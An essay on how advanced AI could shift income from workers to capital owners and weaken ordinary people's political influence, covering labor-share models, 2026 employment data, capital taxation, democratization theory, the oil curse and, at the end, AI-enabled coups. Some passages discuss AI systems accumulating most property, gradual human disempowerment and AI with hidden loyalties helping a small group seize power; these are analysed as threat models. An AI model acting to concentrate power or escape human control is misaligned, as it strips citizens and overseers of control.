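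The same logic applies between countries, since poor ones would lose the advantage of cheap labor.

### Would people keep paying for human work?

The best argument against a shift of income from workers to owners is that people sometimes want a human to do the work, even when a machine could do it equally well. Few people, for example, would pay to watch robots play football. If machines made everything else cheap, customers might spend most of their money on things only people can provide, and workers' share of income could stay high or even rise.

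Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, made this case on the podcast. He thinks performers are a misleading example, because human contact is part of many ordinary jobs. A doctor might leave the paperwork and even the diagnosis to AI but still deliver the news and comfort the patient, and the job survives if patients will pay extra for that.

He also described an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. Some learned that a person had made it, others that AI had. When there was one copy, people valued the human-made print much more highly. When there were 500, the price of the human-made print fell a lot, while that of the AI-made one did not change. Imas thinks buyers of the single print felt a connection to the artist. The result suggests that the human premium is real but can shrink when the product no longer feels personal. Art is an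 easy case, however, and Imas told Patel that economists lack the data to say which jobs have such a premium or how large it is.

Trammell examined the argument in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He starts with a formula that favors it. Let K be the amount of machine-made goods a person consumes and L the amount of human service, and let the person's satisfaction be

$$u(K,L) = 10(1 - e^{-K}) + (1 - e^{-L})$$

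Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services at most 1, so this person cares much less about human services. But the number of machines can keep growing, while the number of humans is limited. Prices are proportional to the satisfaction one more unit would give, which is 10e^(−K) for machine-made goods and e^(−L) for human services. If L stays at 1, human services take about 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. Their share rises because someone who already has many machine-made goods gets almost nothing from one more, but would still value a concert ticket.

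Human service is also a luxury in this model. With K at 5 and L at 1 for the average person, someone with less than about 40% of the average budget would buy none of it, while a very rich person would spend about five-sixths of theirs on it. Economic growth by itself would therefore shift spending toward human work. Trammell points out that the usual models of automation leave this out because they combine everything people buy into a single "output."

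He nevertheless expects the labor share to fall toward zero, mainly because the formula leaves out new kinds of machine-made goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have reasoned that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Singers still receive a negligible share, because people invented cars, phones and many other things to buy. Similarly, original Coca-Cola's share of American soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% today, even though nobody else can make it, because rivals kept introducing other drinks.

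In the formula, inventions raise the limit on how much satisfaction machine-made goods can give. With that limit written as N, the first part becomes N(1 − e^(−K/N)). If N always equals K and L is 1, the share spent on human services is 1/(1 + K), which falls from 50% when K is 1 to 9% when K is 10 and 1% when K is 100. The result therefore depends on whether people run out of new things to want from machines.

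Computing offers evidence on both sides. Patel, citing work by the economist Chad Jones, notes that the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen, even though the world has trillions of times as many transistors as it once did. People were running out of valuable uses for computation nearly as fast as it got cheaper. More recently, though, renting one of Nvidia's H100 chips has become more expensive than it was three years earlier, even with much better chips available. This is apparently because AI has given people more valuable things to do with it.

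Human services also compete for people's time. A person can attend only one event at a time, so they will go to a concert only if they prefer it to everything else they could do that evening. Trammell thinks most people would eventually turn down even a free ride with a human driver if a driverless car were more pleasant. If machine-made experiences become good enough, people might choose no human services at all, however rare or cheap they were.

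People would also spend some of the money on other scarce things, such as beaches, historical artifacts and patented inventions. Rivals might spend ever more on weapons, lawsuits or advertising, where the advantage comes from having more than the other side. Some people would never feel they had enough capital, such as a philanthropist who can always help someone else or a billionaire who wants to explore space. They would save more than everyone else and end up with most of the wealth. Their spending would then largely determine labor's share of income, and little of it would go to workers such as baristas.

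The most direct evidence is Joachim Hubmer's 2023 study of the United States, which the Forethought essay discusses. Hubmer found both of the forces that should protect workers: machines have become cheaper relative to consumer goods, and richer people spend a larger fraction of their budgets on labor-intensive products. The labor share still fell in recent decades because new technology kept creating more uses for capital. This supports Trammell's forecast, but in the period Hubmer studied, people bought most labor-intensive products because only humans could make them. The study therefore provides little evidence of how much people would pay for human work once machines could do it too.

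Even if Imas is right about the total, most workers might not benefit. Trammell notes that a few star entertainers could collect most of the labor income, and typical wages would then still shrink relative to the economy. The outcome Imas hopes for requires many ordinary people to have a human touch that others will pay for, as nurses, teachers or café staff might.

### How far could the capital share rise?

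Albrecht, an economist, finds it plausible that AI will raise the share of income that goes to owners of capital, but doubts that it will reach 100%. People invest in a machine only if it earns enough to cover the value it loses plus a reward for waiting, which he puts at 3–5% a year. As machines multiply, each new one usually earns less. When the return falls to this minimum, people stop adding machines.

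The CES example with an elasticity of 2 shows how early this could happen. Suppose machines earn 12% a year at first and investors need 8%, made up of 5% to cover wear and 3% as the reward for waiting. The return falls to 8% once the capital stock has quadrupled, so the stock stops growing. The capital share is then 50%, compared with the 83% it would have reached if the stock had grown a hundredfold. For the share to keep rising, machines must therefore be easy to substitute for workers, and technology must also keep making them more productive so that investing in them stays worthwhile.

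Fast progress costs investors money too, because it makes existing machines obsolete. Albrecht thinks cutting-edge AI hardware might lose 30% of its value every year, which would raise the minimum return to about 33%. For the labor share to reach zero, the return would have to stay above that level forever. This objection is weaker than it looks, because chips become obsolete when better or cheaper ones replace them, so the amount of useful computing power can grow very quickly even while old chips become worthless.

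In Albrecht's own alternative, the capital share climbs to 60% or 70%, perhaps 80%, and stays there, which would still be around twice its historical level. His criticism is a good argument against the claim that a few dynasties will eventually own everything, but workers worried about their bargaining power can take little comfort from it.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, thinks Albrecht's supply and demand curves miss the point if machines outperform people at everything. But he also thinks Trammell and Patel assume away larger problems without saying so. Their scenario requires humans to keep owning the capital and making sensible decisions among far more capable minds, under laws that protect property of any size. If AI systems could own property, he would expect them to end up with nearly all of it, because they would be the best investors. He agrees that extreme inequality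 follows from Trammell and Patel's assumptions, though whether property rights would survive such a change is a separate problem.

Mowshowitz also doubts that the inequality would be bad in itself. He would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth and a life without aging, even if other people owned galaxies. He does take seriously the objection that great wealth turns into power, so he thinks the distribution of capital matters mostly for its political effects.

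### What the current figures show

American workers' share of income is at a record low. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, wages and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total earned from producing goods and services. If the fourth quarter is similar, 2026 will be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees received less than half.

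The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives a labor share of 52.7% for the same quarter, the lowest since its series began in 1947. The 49.6% figure is lower partly because it leaves out what self-employed people earn from their own work.

Hourly compensation rose 0.7% after inflation over the year to the third quarter, but output per hour rose 2.4% and pre-tax corporate profits grew 23.4%. Workers therefore gained in absolute terms while their share of income shrank. The last row of the CES table shows the same combination on a much larger scale.

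AI cannot be responsible for most of the long decline in workers' share of US income. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), reporting a speech by Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr, says the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. ChatGPT appeared more than twenty years later. Economists disagree about how much of the fall comes from automation, workers' weaker bargaining power, or changes in how businesses record their income, according to International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026). According to Imas, a paper by Atkinson found that the share hasn't fallen at all if one applies the same accounting rules throughout. AI might have contributed to the most recent drop, but the national figure can't show how much.

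Employment data come closer to the question because they distinguish between kinds of work. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two American organizations that study or promote employment. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Employers mostly reduced hiring rather than laying people off.

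This is roughly what one would expect if AI were replacing office workers, but it would also happen without AI. The researchers mention higher interest rates and heavy over-hiring by many companies during the pandemic. The figure of 1.5 million also depends on the assumption that white-collar work would otherwise have kept growing as it did before 2020.

Comparing industries gives more specific evidence about AI than the total does. In industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while in the economy as a whole it hardly changed. But software companies both use a lot of AI and hired heavily during the pandemic, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of AI from the effect of that earlier hiring.

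Other assessments from 2026 are cautious. In a July speech, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, Barr (2026) saw little evidence that AI was displacing workers across the economy, but some evidence that it had made it harder for young people to enter certain occupations. Imas described a similar pattern in software, where companies were still hiring junior developers, though somewhat fewer than the earlier trend implied, and demand for senior developers had if anything grown.

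So far AI also seems to help weaker workers catch up in some jobs. In an experiment that Barr describes, college-educated professionals wrote short reports and analyses with and without AI. The tool cut the time they needed by 40% and raised quality by 18%, and those who had done worst without it improved the most. If wages followed the same pattern, pay could become more equal among workers, but workers as a group could still gain or lose relative to owners. The experiment also tested AI that assists people, whereas Trammell and Patel write about AI that replaces them.

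Many workers could also lose income without much change in the unemployment rate. American telephone companies took about twenty years, from 1920 to 1940, to replace their operators with automatic switches. Imas said that most of the operators found other work, but at lower pay. A change this slow barely affects the unemployment rate, and governments may not respond to it as they would to a sudden crisis.

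### Taxing capital that can move

Trammell and Patel mainly propose Piketty's remedy, a worldwide tax on capital with much higher rates for the largest fortunes. They think full automation would remove one traditional objection to it, since governments would no longer need to let people keep high incomes to encourage hard work. But the tax would discourage saving, and in an economy that grows by building more machines, less saving means slower growth. They would accept slower growth to keep ownership widely spread.

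They would tax large inheritances especially heavily and subsidize small ones. People seem to care less about what their heirs will have than about their own future spending, and about half of inherited money is left over because someone died sooner than planned. A tax on inheritances should therefore reduce saving by less than a tax on the living would. Land and natural resources are even better to tax in one respect, because nobody can move them abroad or produce less of them. But resources account for only about 5% of world income, too little to offset the inequality in everything else.

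How heavy a tax needs to be depends on its purpose. Mowshowitz argues that in such a rich world, a very small tax would let everyone live in great comfort. Preventing the largest fortunes from pulling away from all others would take a far heavier tax. A tax on consumption could pay for the comfort, and Trammell and Patel accept that it could even out living standards. But they prefer to redistribute capital itself because they want to spread the power that comes with owning it.

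Imas prefers giving people shares to sending them checks for a similar reason. Someone who lives on a government check depends on whoever is in office, whereas a shareholder has a property right. But it is hard to choose which shares to give, because a fund of today's leading AI companies could become worthless if an unknown robotics firm overtakes them. Trammell adds that a government can choose the tax and the benefit separately, so it could tax consumption and use the revenue to buy shares for everyone.

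Albrecht objects that workers would end up paying a capital tax. If savers insist on a certain return after tax, they will invest less until machines are scarce enough to earn that return again. With fewer machines, workers produce less and earn less. In the example above, investment stopped at a return of 8%. With a tax of one-ninth on what machines earn, the return before tax must be 9%. The capital stock is then 36% smaller and wages are 10% lower. The tax raises only about four-fifths of what workers lose, so they would be slightly worse off even if the government gave them all the revenue.

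The example exaggerates the effect by assuming that savers would refuse any lower return, but the argument is strong while people live mainly on wages. It weakens as wages become a small part of income, because people who own nothing and earn little can gain more from the tax revenue than they can lose in pay. A capital tax could therefore hurt workers if it came while they still depended on wages, but by the time it was safe for them, the owners might already be powerful enough to block it.

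A country that taxes capital on its own also risks losing investment to other countries. Investors seldom ship existing machines abroad, but they can put all their new investment in a country with lower taxes. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor who starts with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which then raises its tax. At an interest rate of 5%, the investor would have to reinvest income in the low-tax country for around a decade before it held twice as much of the capital as the other. At an interest rate of 100%, which they think an economy of self-building machines might allow, this would take no more than a year. A government would then have a few months to notice its mistake, rather than the several years it has today.

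Automation would also let owners invest their capital in more places. Factories currently have to be near workers with the right skills. A factory run by robots could be built in an empty desert, and eventually perhaps on the open sea or in space, where no country collects taxes.

An international agreement could in principle stop people from using low-tax countries to avoid tax. Mowshowitz believes the major powers could impose a worldwide wealth tax if they wanted to, although he thinks one proposed for California alone would drive away the state's technology investors. Pressure on tax havens has some precedent. A 2010 American law threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from the United States if they hid American customers' accounts, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy.

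That threat worked because the American economy was much larger than the Swiss one. The size of a country's economy has so far depended mostly on its population and technology. In an economy of self-building machines, a tax haven that attracted enough capital could outgrow the countries trying to punish it, and might become a military threat to them. Trammell and Patel's one hope, which they call tenuous, is that AI will make cheating on a tax agreement easier to detect and punishment harder to avoid.

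## Why would people who lose economic value lose political influence?

People whose work nobody needs can still vote, sue and protest. Writers who expect them to lose influence anyway argue that rulers and the rich have shared power mainly because refusing would have hurt them, and that automation would let them refuse with little harm to themselves. The strength of this argument depends on why democracy spread and what has kept it going.

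### When elites share power

In the nineteenth century, the rich in several European countries gave the vote to poorer people, who could then be expected to tax them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that they did this to prevent revolution. Paying the poor off would have cost less, but the poor had little reason to trust that the payments would continue after the unrest ended, whereas the vote gave them lasting power.

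In a small example, a society of 100 people has a total income of 10,000. Twenty rich people receive 300 each and eighty poor people receive 50 each. A revolution would destroy 53% of the economy and leave the rest to the poor. They would gain by revolting, because each would have about 59 instead of 50.

Suppose taxes can't exceed 20%, because people would hide their income above that rate. If the state taxes everyone at 20% and shares out the money equally, a poor person ends up with 60, instead of 50 without the tax, and a rich person ends up with 260. If the poor have the vote, they can set this tax every year, and 60 is slightly better for them than revolution. Without the vote, they get the money only in years of unrest. Suppose unrest has broken out this year and has a one-in-three chance of recurring in any later year, and people value each year's income 10% less than the previous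 year's. Years of unrest then carry 40% of the weight people give to present and future income. Redistribution in those years alone gives the poor a weighted average of only 54 a year, which is worse than revolution, so they revolt.

The rich have one more option, which Acemoglu (2026), in *Political Economy Lectures 8 and 9*, adds to the model. They can use force, at the cost of a fraction κ of everyone's income in each year of unrest. If the vote would satisfy the poor and temporary payments would not, the rich share power when

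$$s\,\kappa\,y_r > y_r - y_d$$

Here s is the weight of years of unrest (0.4), y_r is a rich person's income before tax (300), and y_d is their income under democracy (260). The left side is the average cost of repression, and the right side is the cost of democracy, which is 40. The rich extend the vote if repression costs more than one-third of their income in a year of unrest. If it costs 40%, for example, the average cost is 48 and they extend the vote, but if it costs 10%, the average is 12 and they repress.

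In another paper, Acemoglu and Robinson argue that protesters may read small concessions as weakness and demand more, which leaves elites to choose between repression and full democracy.

Britain is their main historical case. The Reform Act of 1832 followed years of riots. The prime minister, Earl Grey, opposed universal suffrage but told Parliament that he wanted reform to make revolution unnecessary. The act raised the electorate to 813,000 and left about 23 million people without a vote. The next extension, in 1867, followed riots in Hyde Park and raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. Taxes then rose from 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927.

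Germany had the strongest socialist party in Europe but got a welfare state before it got democracy. In the model, this can happen where unrest is a constant threat, because the poor can then believe that welfare payments will continue, and the rich can keep the peace without extending the vote to them.

*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel 2026) reviews the literature and finds that fear of revolt is unlikely to have been the main cause of democratization, partly because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. That seems a poor test, since rioters can do serious damage without guns. But von Knebel also points out that most of Europe's universal suffrage laws came around major wars, when governments needed soldiers and taxes, and that industrialists increasingly needed educated workers. If these needs are the better explanation, automation threatens people's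 political influence at least as much as it would if fear of revolt were the main cause, because it would replace these soldiers and workers.

Automation should matter less to people's political influence if elites extended the vote because their values changed or because rival factions wanted new supporters. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that both motives played a part, especially in extending the vote to women. Acemoglu says that some evidence fits the theory that elites extended the vote to avoid revolution, and that much work remains.

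### What automation does to the bargain

Automated police and soldiers would make repression easier, because human forces have to be paid, may refuse orders and often have relatives among the protesters. Automated labor would also make it easier, because a government could jail half the workforce without losing the output it would lose today.

Automated labor also makes democracy more expensive for the rich. Suppose they now receive 95% of the same total income, or 475 each, while the poor receive about 6 each. A 20% tax would leave a poor person with 25, far less than the 59 they could get from a revolution. But higher taxes may be possible, since taxing the owners of machines doesn't make the machines produce less. At 60%, a poor person would have 62.5 and a rich person 250.

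| Who does the work | Who keeps order | Cost of democracy to a rich person | Average cost of repression | What the rich choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | 40 | 48 | Share power |
| People | Machines | 40 | 12 | Repress |
| Machines | People | 225 | 76 | Repress |
| Machines | Machines | 225 | 19 | Repress |

The table assumes that repression costs 40% of income with human forces and 10% with automated ones. These numbers are invented, but they hardly affect the result in the third row. Even if repression consumed everything the rich earned in years of unrest, it would cost them 190 on average, less than the 225 they would lose under democracy. Acemoglu derives a general version of this result, in which the rich will spend more on repression as inequality rises. Democracy emerges only at intermediate levels of inequality, because the poor have no reason to revolt in a very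 equal society and the rich have too much to lose from democracy in a very unequal one.

Surveillance could also make unrest rarer, which would reduce the average cost of repression and the credibility of any promise to keep paying. Owners might be able to lock or disable their AI systems, leaving rebels with very little to capture. If a revolution destroyed more than 95% of the economy, the poor in the second half of the table would be better off not rebelling. The model also assumes that every revolution succeeds, which would be implausible if the rebels faced an automated army.

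A more serious limitation here is that the model starts with elites in power and examines whether they will share it. The 2000 version assumes that the vote cannot be taken away once it has been extended. Citizens of today's democracies already have the vote, so elites would have to take power back, which is risky. Acemoglu and Robinson (2001) allow for this in *A Theory of Political Transitions*. They argue that redistribution gives the rich a motive for a coup, and that very unequal democracies are therefore less likely to last. This is consistent with the table, but carrying out a coup requires more than a motive.

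### Three accounts of the loss of influence

In *Is Democracy a Fad?*, Garfinkel notes that nearly all states have been dictatorships since the first ones formed about five thousand years ago, and that democracy has been common for only about two hundred years. He then argues that trends of this length can reverse, as Greek democracy and the European witch hunts did. This is the weakest part of his argument, because he doesn't count how often long trends end, and he acknowledges that Christianity and Islam have spread for much longer without a reversal.

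He then uses Acemoglu and Robinson's work on industrialization to explain why democracy spread when it did. Peasants can divide up an estate and farm it, but workers who divided up a car factory would ruin it, and its owner can also threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Industrialists therefore had less to fear from voters than landowners did, and they benefited from tax-funded schools. Refusing reform was also riskier for them, because crowds gathered more easily in cities, governments depended on mass armies, and long supply chains made disorder expensive.

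Garfinkel's last premises are that machines will eventually do everything people do, better and more cheaply, and that elites would then gain nothing from an educated population and could ignore strikes and draft resistance. Elites would also face a large class of people who live on welfare payments and have good reasons to demand radical redistribution. He concludes that democracy will probably recede within the next several centuries, though he warns against trusting any theory of democratization too much. The argument would be only slightly weaker without his first two premises, but its conclusion would then be only as reliable as its theory of democratization.

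*The Intelligence Curse*, by Drago and Laine, focuses more on revenue. A government funded mainly by taxes on people's work has a financial reason to build schools, roads and reliable courts, which a rentier state, funded mainly by income from a resource such as oil, lacks. Drago and Laine expect states funded mainly by taxes on AI companies to behave like rentier states. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

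Drago and Laine think AI would be worse than oil in two respects. Oil runs out, so its owners have some reason to develop the rest of the economy, and even an oil state needs people as officials and soldiers. One objection to the comparison is that oil states sell to foreigners, whereas AI companies would need customers, and people without wages can't buy much. They reply that companies and governments could mostly trade with one another, in land, energy, chips and robots, to serve the goals of whoever controls them.

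*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and co-authors, does not assume that some group of people comes out ahead. It argues that the economy, culture and the state serve human interests fairly well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and the systems can't run without human work and thought. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society that could do without human work and thought.

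A company that replaces its workers with AI can earn more and spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising. This makes laws and public attitudes more favorable to replacing workers, which lets the company earn still more. Former workers have less to spend, so other companies give less weight to what they want. The state collects more tax from AI and less from wages. AI systems also produce more of the news, entertainment and companionship that shape people's opinions. Ideas that badly harmed their believers used to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading such ideas.

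Solving the economic problem can also make the political one worse. If the state taxes AI and pays everyone an income, citizens depend on the state but no longer fund it, which shifts leverage from them to the state.

It is more certain that the economy, culture and the state affect one another than that these effects would harm people. Kulveit and his co-authors argue that the links between these systems neither inherently favor nor oppose human interests, so a failure in one can spread to the others. But the same links can also spread a success, as when voters tax a company that has grown too powerful. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a different objection, that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress while people gradually lose control. A society with failing institutions might not be able to keep building better AI.

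| Account | Why people have influence now | What automation changes | Who gains control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garfinkel | Elites fear unrest and need workers and soldiers | Refusing democracy becomes cheap and accepting it becomes expensive | A wealthy elite |
| *The Intelligence Curse* | People's work brings in taxes and profits | Governments and companies live on AI income | States and companies with AI income |
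| Kulveit | Economy, culture and state all run on human participation | AI replaces people in all three, and each loss speeds up the others | Possibly no human at all |

Spreading the ownership of AI would weaken Garfinkel's elite and again give governments a reason to care about citizens' income. It would do less to prevent the process that Kulveit and his co-authors describe, in which the owners themselves may hand over decisions to AI systems to keep up with competitors.

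### Does oil money weaken democracy?

Oil states offer a partial test, because their governments already have a large income that doesn't come from their citizens' work. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries that depended more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he accounted for their income and earlier level of democracy. He found some support for three explanations: low taxes and generous spending reduce citizens' demand for a say in government, oil money pays for security forces, and oil wealth doesn't bring the education and skilled jobs that usually come with growth. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), he reported that since about 1980, oil producers had been 50% more likely than other countries to have autocratic governments.

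Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that oil states differ from other countries in many ways besides oil. Saudi Arabia might well be a monarchy without it. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they tracked 168 countries, some from as early as 1800, to see whether each became less democratic as its own resource income grew. They found no such effect, and in many versions of the test, countries became more democratic.

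Jørgen Andersen and Ross answered in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that foreign companies kept much of the oil profit until governments nationalized the industry in the 1970s. They reanalyzed Haber and Menaldo's data, allowing oil's effect to change around 1980, and found that oil did hinder transitions to democracy in the later period. This makes sense if the cause is government revenue, since oil that enriches a foreign company gives a ruler little independence. But it also means the evidence for the curse comes from only a few decades.

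Kevin Tsui's *More Oil, Less Democracy* (2011) studied how oil discoveries, whose size depends largely on geology, affect democracy. Thirty years after a discovery of 100 billion barrels, roughly what Iraq started with, a country's democracy score was almost 20 percentage points below its previous trend. Few countries have found that much oil, so the typical effect is far smaller.

Established democracies seem to be much safer. *The Intelligence Curse* cites a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with a capable civil service and an active press, when it found oil in 1969. Botswana is a more surprising exception because it was very poor. Prospectors found diamonds there in 1967, a year after independence, and it has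 held regular multiparty elections ever since. In 2024, the party that had governed since independence lost an election and left office.

The evidence suggests that income that doesn't depend on citizens, such as oil revenue, helps autocrats stay in power but rarely destroys a working democracy. This may not apply to AI, however. Norway still gets some 70% of its revenue from sources other than oil, and it still depends on human workers, officials and soldiers. Oil removes only the leverage people have as taxpayers, while AI might also remove the leverage they have through their work.

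AI could also threaten democracy less than oil does in one way. Von Knebel notes that people who can't move their wealth have more to fear from taxes, and so more reason to support authoritarian rule. Oil producers can't move their fields, but AI companies can build their next data center in another country. Their owners might therefore tolerate elections, although voters would find it harder to tax them.

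### Do votes and courts need economic leverage behind them?

The essay *The benevolence of the butcher* imagines 10,000 people who own all the AGI and robots, trade among themselves, and leave everyone else to fend for themselves. Its title alludes to Adam Smith's remark that we get our dinner from the butcher's self-interest. Its author thinks a basic income paid from AI profits would depend on the owners' benevolence instead.

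A commenter replied that states can use force to collect taxes, so they don't rely on benevolence, and that in a democracy the voters control the state. Owners depend on the law as much as anyone, since most of a fortune consists of legal titles that courts and police enforce. AI systems that reliably follow instructions might even strengthen formal authority. An elected government formally commands the army, so such systems would not give the owners an advantage over it. The commenter also doubted that American democracy survives mainly because workers receive 60% of income rather than none.

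The commenter's argument is a good reply to the idea that democracy automatically ends when people's labor loses its economic value. The essay's author answered that institutions nobody needs would survive for a while, until the powerful noticed how much they could get away with. The commenter partly agreed, conceding that soldiers who might refuse an order are an informal check on power, and that a country with automated forces would need formal checks to replace that check.

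People can also keep the vote but lose influence. In another of Acemoglu's models, members of an elite spend money on lobbying, bribery or intimidation. When citizens gain the vote, the elite spends more, and in the simplest version it spends just enough to get its way as often as before. The elite is more likely to get its way when it has more to gain, has fewer members, or can buy more influence with each dollar. AI could plausibly bring about all three. But if democratic rules limit what the money can buy, citizens do win more often. Laws on campaign spending and lobbying may therefore matter as much as the vote.

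### Could democracy survive out of habit?

Pensioners are the best example of people who have influence without working. *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us* calls them the most powerful group in every Western country and gives institutional inertia as the most likely reason AI might not disempower people. The example shows that individuals can keep their influence after they stop producing anything, but it doesn't show that a whole population could, because pensioners live in countries where other people still work and serve in the army.

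Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, expects rich democracies to cope better than poor ones, because elections push politicians to respond to new problems and rich countries have more money to respond with. In the decades after the Second World War, 75% of countries in the most developed fifth were democracies, compared with 9% in the bottom two-fifths. But until now, rich countries have also had economically valuable workers, so the correlation doesn't show whether wealth would protect democracy without them.

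Democratic habits have offered little protection once a democracy starts to erode. Von Knebel cites a study in which only about a fifth of democracies that began to turn autocratic avoided a breakdown. This figure excludes democracies that never began to erode, so it probably makes democracy look more fragile than it is.

Drago and Laine accept that institutions have inertia but think that incentives win in the long run. *The Intelligence Curse* gives the example of bronze, which was so scarce that only a small warrior elite could be armed with it. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large infantry forces, and power spread more widely. States that did not reorganize to compete risked losing to their rivals. These changes took many generations, though, so the example is compatible with democratic habits outlasting everyone now alive. It is hard to say whether AI would speed up the process.

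Recent history is weak evidence either way. Politics became less authoritarian as people moved into offices, which seems to count against the idea that leverage comes from doing essential physical work. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* replies that France's economy is about 80% services, but workers in the remaining 20% can still paralyze the country. The paper offers this answer reluctantly because it is so hard to disprove. It implies that nothing need change until machines replace the last essential workers.

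### Would easier redistribution protect people?

Under full automation, high taxes would no longer discourage work, although they could still discourage saving. Voters could therefore tax a larger share of income with less harm to the economy than today, and a democracy that survived could be very generous.

Easier redistribution also gives the rich a stronger motive to prevent democracy from surviving. In the example, raising the feasible tax from 20% to 60% made the vote attractive enough to stop a revolution, but it also made the rich prefer repression. Easier redistribution therefore helps people whose political power is already secure and may hurt those who still need elites to agree to share power.

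Boix offers a partial answer. An extra dollar matters less to someone who is already rich, so economic growth should make the wealthy more willing to pay taxes, but also more willing to pay for repression. Growth favors democracy only if something besides the expense deters them from repression, such as personal danger or a bad conscience.

Rulers can also share wealth without giving up power. *The Intelligence Curse* discusses work by Eibl and Hertog, who found that threats of revolt led most Gulf monarchies to build welfare states. Their citizens received money and services, but not control of the government.

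### The capacity to disrupt

People can also have leverage because they can cause disruption. Someone with no job can still block a road, cut a power line or join a riot. This fits the bargaining model well, in which the poor get the vote because they could wreck half the economy, not because they could strike. Losing their wages would only make them more willing to wreck it.

An automated economy might be easier to disrupt in some respects, because it would depend on data centers, power plants and cables that people can find on a map. The commenter on *The benevolence of the butcher* adds that AI could help large numbers of people coordinate to break the law, which is usually the hardest part of a revolt.

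*When The Future Doesn't Need Us* argues that a group needs both leverage, through violence or work, and the ability to act together to have political influence. Medieval peasants grew all the food but were too scattered to use that leverage. Soviet citizens could read and had telephones, but the state monitored and censored their communications. With AI, a government could assign the equivalent of a skilled intelligence analyst to every citizen.

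Hariri and Wingender's finding that mass resistance achieves less against regimes with advanced weapons also suggests that people become less able to disrupt the economy as the state's technology improves. This ability would probably still outlast their leverage as workers, because halting an economy takes fewer people than running one. A threat to cut power lines may win a larger welfare payment, but it is much less useful for deciding how courts, schools or AI systems should operate. It also gives the government a reason to invest in surveillance and automated policing, which would end people's ability to disrupt the economy.

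## Could the people who control the most advanced AI take power over everyone else?

A few people could take power with advanced AI if it could do the work of the soldiers and officials they now depend on, and if nobody else had AI nearly as good. Neither condition seems to be met yet, but some researchers think both could be within a decade or so. These researchers worry at least as much about presidents and dictators as about the heads of AI companies. Such a takeover would be deliberate, unlike the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and co-authors describe.

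### Why rulers need other people

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that power is spread through a society because even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, many of whom can refuse to help. Established democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A general who wants to overthrow the government has to start by talking to people who may report him.

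This dependence also makes dictators govern badly. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, the political scientist Gunitsky (2026) notes that the generals who win wars are also best placed to stage a coup, so rulers tend to prefer loyal subordinates to talented ones. Rulers could use AI to avoid this trade-off, either by monitoring subordinates more closely or by replacing them. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of the federal government's operations within two years. The announcement is weak evidence of what AI can do, but it suggests that rulers want AI to do this work.

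Gunitsky and his co-author, the security expert Bruce Schneier, expect such rulers to become dependent on a smaller group, the engineers who maintain the AI. A ruler can't easily check the engineers' work, and they could delay a warning or hide a threat during a revolt. Russia's government already needs people with technical skills. When IT specialists began leaving after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, it let tech workers defer military service and subsidized their mortgages. This is a good argument about AI systems that need human maintenance, but it would no longer apply if AI could build and repair AI, which is the case Forethought worries about most.

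Surveillance is also less useful to a ruler than it may seem. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) points out that police still have to act on what the cameras record, and they can shirk or defect. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) adds that rulers must choose how suspicious a person has to look before the system flags them. Suppose 1,000 people in a country of 10 million are plotting against the ruler. A system that catches 90% of plotters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag 900 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people. A higher threshold might cut the false alarms to 1,000 but catch only 300 plotters.

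Even accurate surveillance can provoke resistance from the officials it targets. A Chinese system called Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for offenses such as embezzlement. According to Gunitsky, local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. Robots that could replace the police would weaken all these limits, because the limits depend on rulers needing people to enforce their decisions.

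### Loyalty, hidden loyalty and exclusive access

Forethought's report is about AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. It identifies three things that would make a coup with such AI more likely.

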